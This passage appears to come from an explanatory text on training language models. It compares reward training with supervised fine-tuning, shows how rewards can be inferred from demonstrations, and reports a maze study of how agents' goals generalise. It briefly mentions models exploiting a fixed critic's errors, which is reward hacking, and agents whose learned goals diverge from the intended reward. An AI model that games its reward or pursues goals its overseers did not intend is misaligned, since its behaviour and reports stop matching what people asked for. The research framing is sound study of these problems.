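In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, for example 1 if a calculation is correct and 0 if it isn't. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the rules of a task change. In their card game, the model has to write a calculation that uses four cards and equals 24. In training, a jack, queen or king counts as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" in training and has to use "left" and "right" in the test.

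Both methods started from the same copy of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and used the same amount of computation. The table shows success under the new rules, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation:

| | Starting model | After reward training | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
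| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reward training always helped, though only slightly in the card game. It needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's rambling answers couldn't be scored. It also failed to restore performance under the new rules when the model had already had too much supervised training.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attributed poor generalization to the training examples rather than the method. Jacks counted as 10 in every training prompt, so a model could fit the data without using the instruction that gave their value. They tested this explanation with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, by telling the model to answer in numbers while the program accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model succeeded nearly as often as in training, so it was solving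 the puzzle while ignoring the new instructions.

They then gave the four moves random names in each training prompt and stated their meanings. Models trained on these prompts did much better when the moves had new names. Adding written reasoning helped with larger puzzles. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reward training on their tests. As with the robots trained in many homes, varying a feature in the demonstrations taught the model to respond to it.

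Ren and colleagues later found that generalisation also depends on the length of training, the quality of the data and the ability of the model. They reproduced the weak generalisation when they trained on their mathematics data once, but generalisation often improved when they trained on the same data eight times. Performance on other subjects first fell and then recovered. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. With lower-quality mathematics solutions, its programming score fell to 20.4%. Weaker models learned to write longer responses without reasoning much better.

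Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons of reward training and supervised fine-tuning gave the two methods different amounts of data. Reward training produced eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while supervised fine-tuning was usually given one correct solution. When each method had about 138,000 attempts, supervised fine-tuning generalised about as well as reward training to subjects outside mathematics. It did better than reward training when 90% of its examples came from the reward-trained model and 10% from another, stronger model. The larger datasets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which also helped on other subjects.

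The original slogan is therefore too strong, but these results don't make rewards unnecessary. Hou and colleagues took most of their best examples from a model already trained with rewards, and Lin and colleagues generated their written reasoning the same way. Someone had to be able to score answers before such good demonstrations could be produced. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the difference in the data, and filters the supervised examples to narrow the gap for models that process images.

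Each of these tests has a correct answer that a program can check. They show whether a model can still solve a problem under a new rule, but no program can check whether an answer reflects the values its demonstrator had in mind.

### Inferring a reward from example answers

IRL is a way to infer a reward from demonstrations when nobody can write one down. Sun and van der Schaar recommend it for language models because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to express in a formula. The more common approach is to infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers, which requires collecting those choices as well as demonstrations.

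IRL can learn a reward that only encodes the demonstrator's policy, and this is harder to prevent with text. AIRL's state-only reward no longer prevents it, because the state after each token contains that token. The reward can then equal log π for the token just written, which reduces IRL to behavioural cloning.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses a reward that is close to this on purpose:

reward = log π(fine-tuned) − log π(pretrained)

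It favours answers that supervised fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose we now train the pretrained model on this reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from where it started:

maximise: average reward − β × divergence from the pretrained model

If β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π(pretrained) × exp(reward), which is the fine-tuned policy. If β is smaller, the best policy exaggerates the changes made by fine-tuning. The reward therefore contains no information about the demonstrator beyond what cloning already extracted. It can still be useful, because the model can be trained with it on prompts that have no written answer.

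Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to written reasoning. A critic that only separates the expert's solutions from the model's would learn to recognise the expert's style. They avoided this as follows:

1. Label as good all the expert's solutions, and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer.
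2. Label as bad the model's other solutions, and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.
3. Train the critic to estimate the probability D that the text up to a given token belongs to a good solution.
4. Reward the model with log D − log(1 − D), let it practise, and repeat with its new solutions.

The experiments tested three models on school arithmetic, medical questions and general science. In 7 of the 9 combinations of model and subject, at least one of the method's three versions beat supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, accuracy was 85.8% with a reward at the end of each solution, 38.4% with a reward at every token, and 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. The critic was also useful by itself. Choosing the solution it scored highest improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it identified the step where a solution went wrong with up to 86.1%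 accuracy.

Two other methods train a critic and a model together, without a program that checks answers. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic compares the model's answer with the expert's, and both learn to reason before they respond. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) rewards the model more when the critic rates its answer as more likely to be one of the reference answers. Neither method needs examples of the expert's reasoning. Updating the critic during training is meant to keep the model from exploiting a fixed critic's errors, as Liu and Zhang's robot learner did.

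These methods make better use of demonstrations, but they don't establish what the demonstrator values. Fanconi and colleagues label a solution as good largely based on whether it reaches the expert's answer, which works well for arithmetic. A critic trained on the cheese transcripts would learn to reward a preference for cream cheese, but the transcripts would still not show whether to reward cream cheese for its price or its nationality.

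### Goals after reward training

Reward training produces a policy. The reward shapes the model's weights during training, but the model doesn't use it to choose actions in new situations. Even if the reward was exactly right, many policies earn the same reward in training but act differently in other situations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small agents in mazes. Each 8 by 8 maze contained a coloured shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. If red crosses are the only objects in training, an agent that looks for red things earns as much there as one that looks for crosses.

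Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on 8 possible second objects, which made 108 agents in all. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, running each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects 100 times. They modeled each agent's choices as a softmax over its scores for the objects. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although they had never had to choose between objects in training.

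The agents' preferences depended on more than the latest reward. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, a known bias of this kind of neural network. Agents still favoured features of their first object after training on a second. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and hardly learned to value the new one.

A simple model reproduces these effects. It gives each colour and shape a weight, and each stage of training adjusts the weights of the current object's features until its value reaches a target:

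w(new) = w + Sᵀφ × (target − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Here *w* lists the weights, φ marks which features the object has, and S describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses that feature with others. If all features are equally easy to learn and the network never confuses them, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its two features, and each of those weights rises by half the shortfall in that value.

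Suppose the target is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red diamond raises the weights for red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is now worth 1, so training on it adds 0.5 each to the weights for red and cross. The final weights are 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. If the agent has to choose between a black diamond and a black cross, it favours the diamond by 1 to 0.5 and reaches it first 62% of the time under the softmax formula, even though its latest training rewarded only crosses. If the two stages were reversed, it would favour the cross.

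Brown and Young extended the experiment to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. Their model used 57 shared parameters to predict each agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had an effect but explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

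The scores in this experiment are an inferred utility function, and the demonstrator is a policy that learned from a known reward. To predict such an agent, one still has to observe its choices or know how it was trained, because the reward function alone would not distinguish the agent that likes crosses from the one that likes red. It is unknown how well this applies to language models, since the agents all used one small type of network in one kind of maze, each training history was run only once, and a colour and a shape combine much more simply than the values in a model spec.
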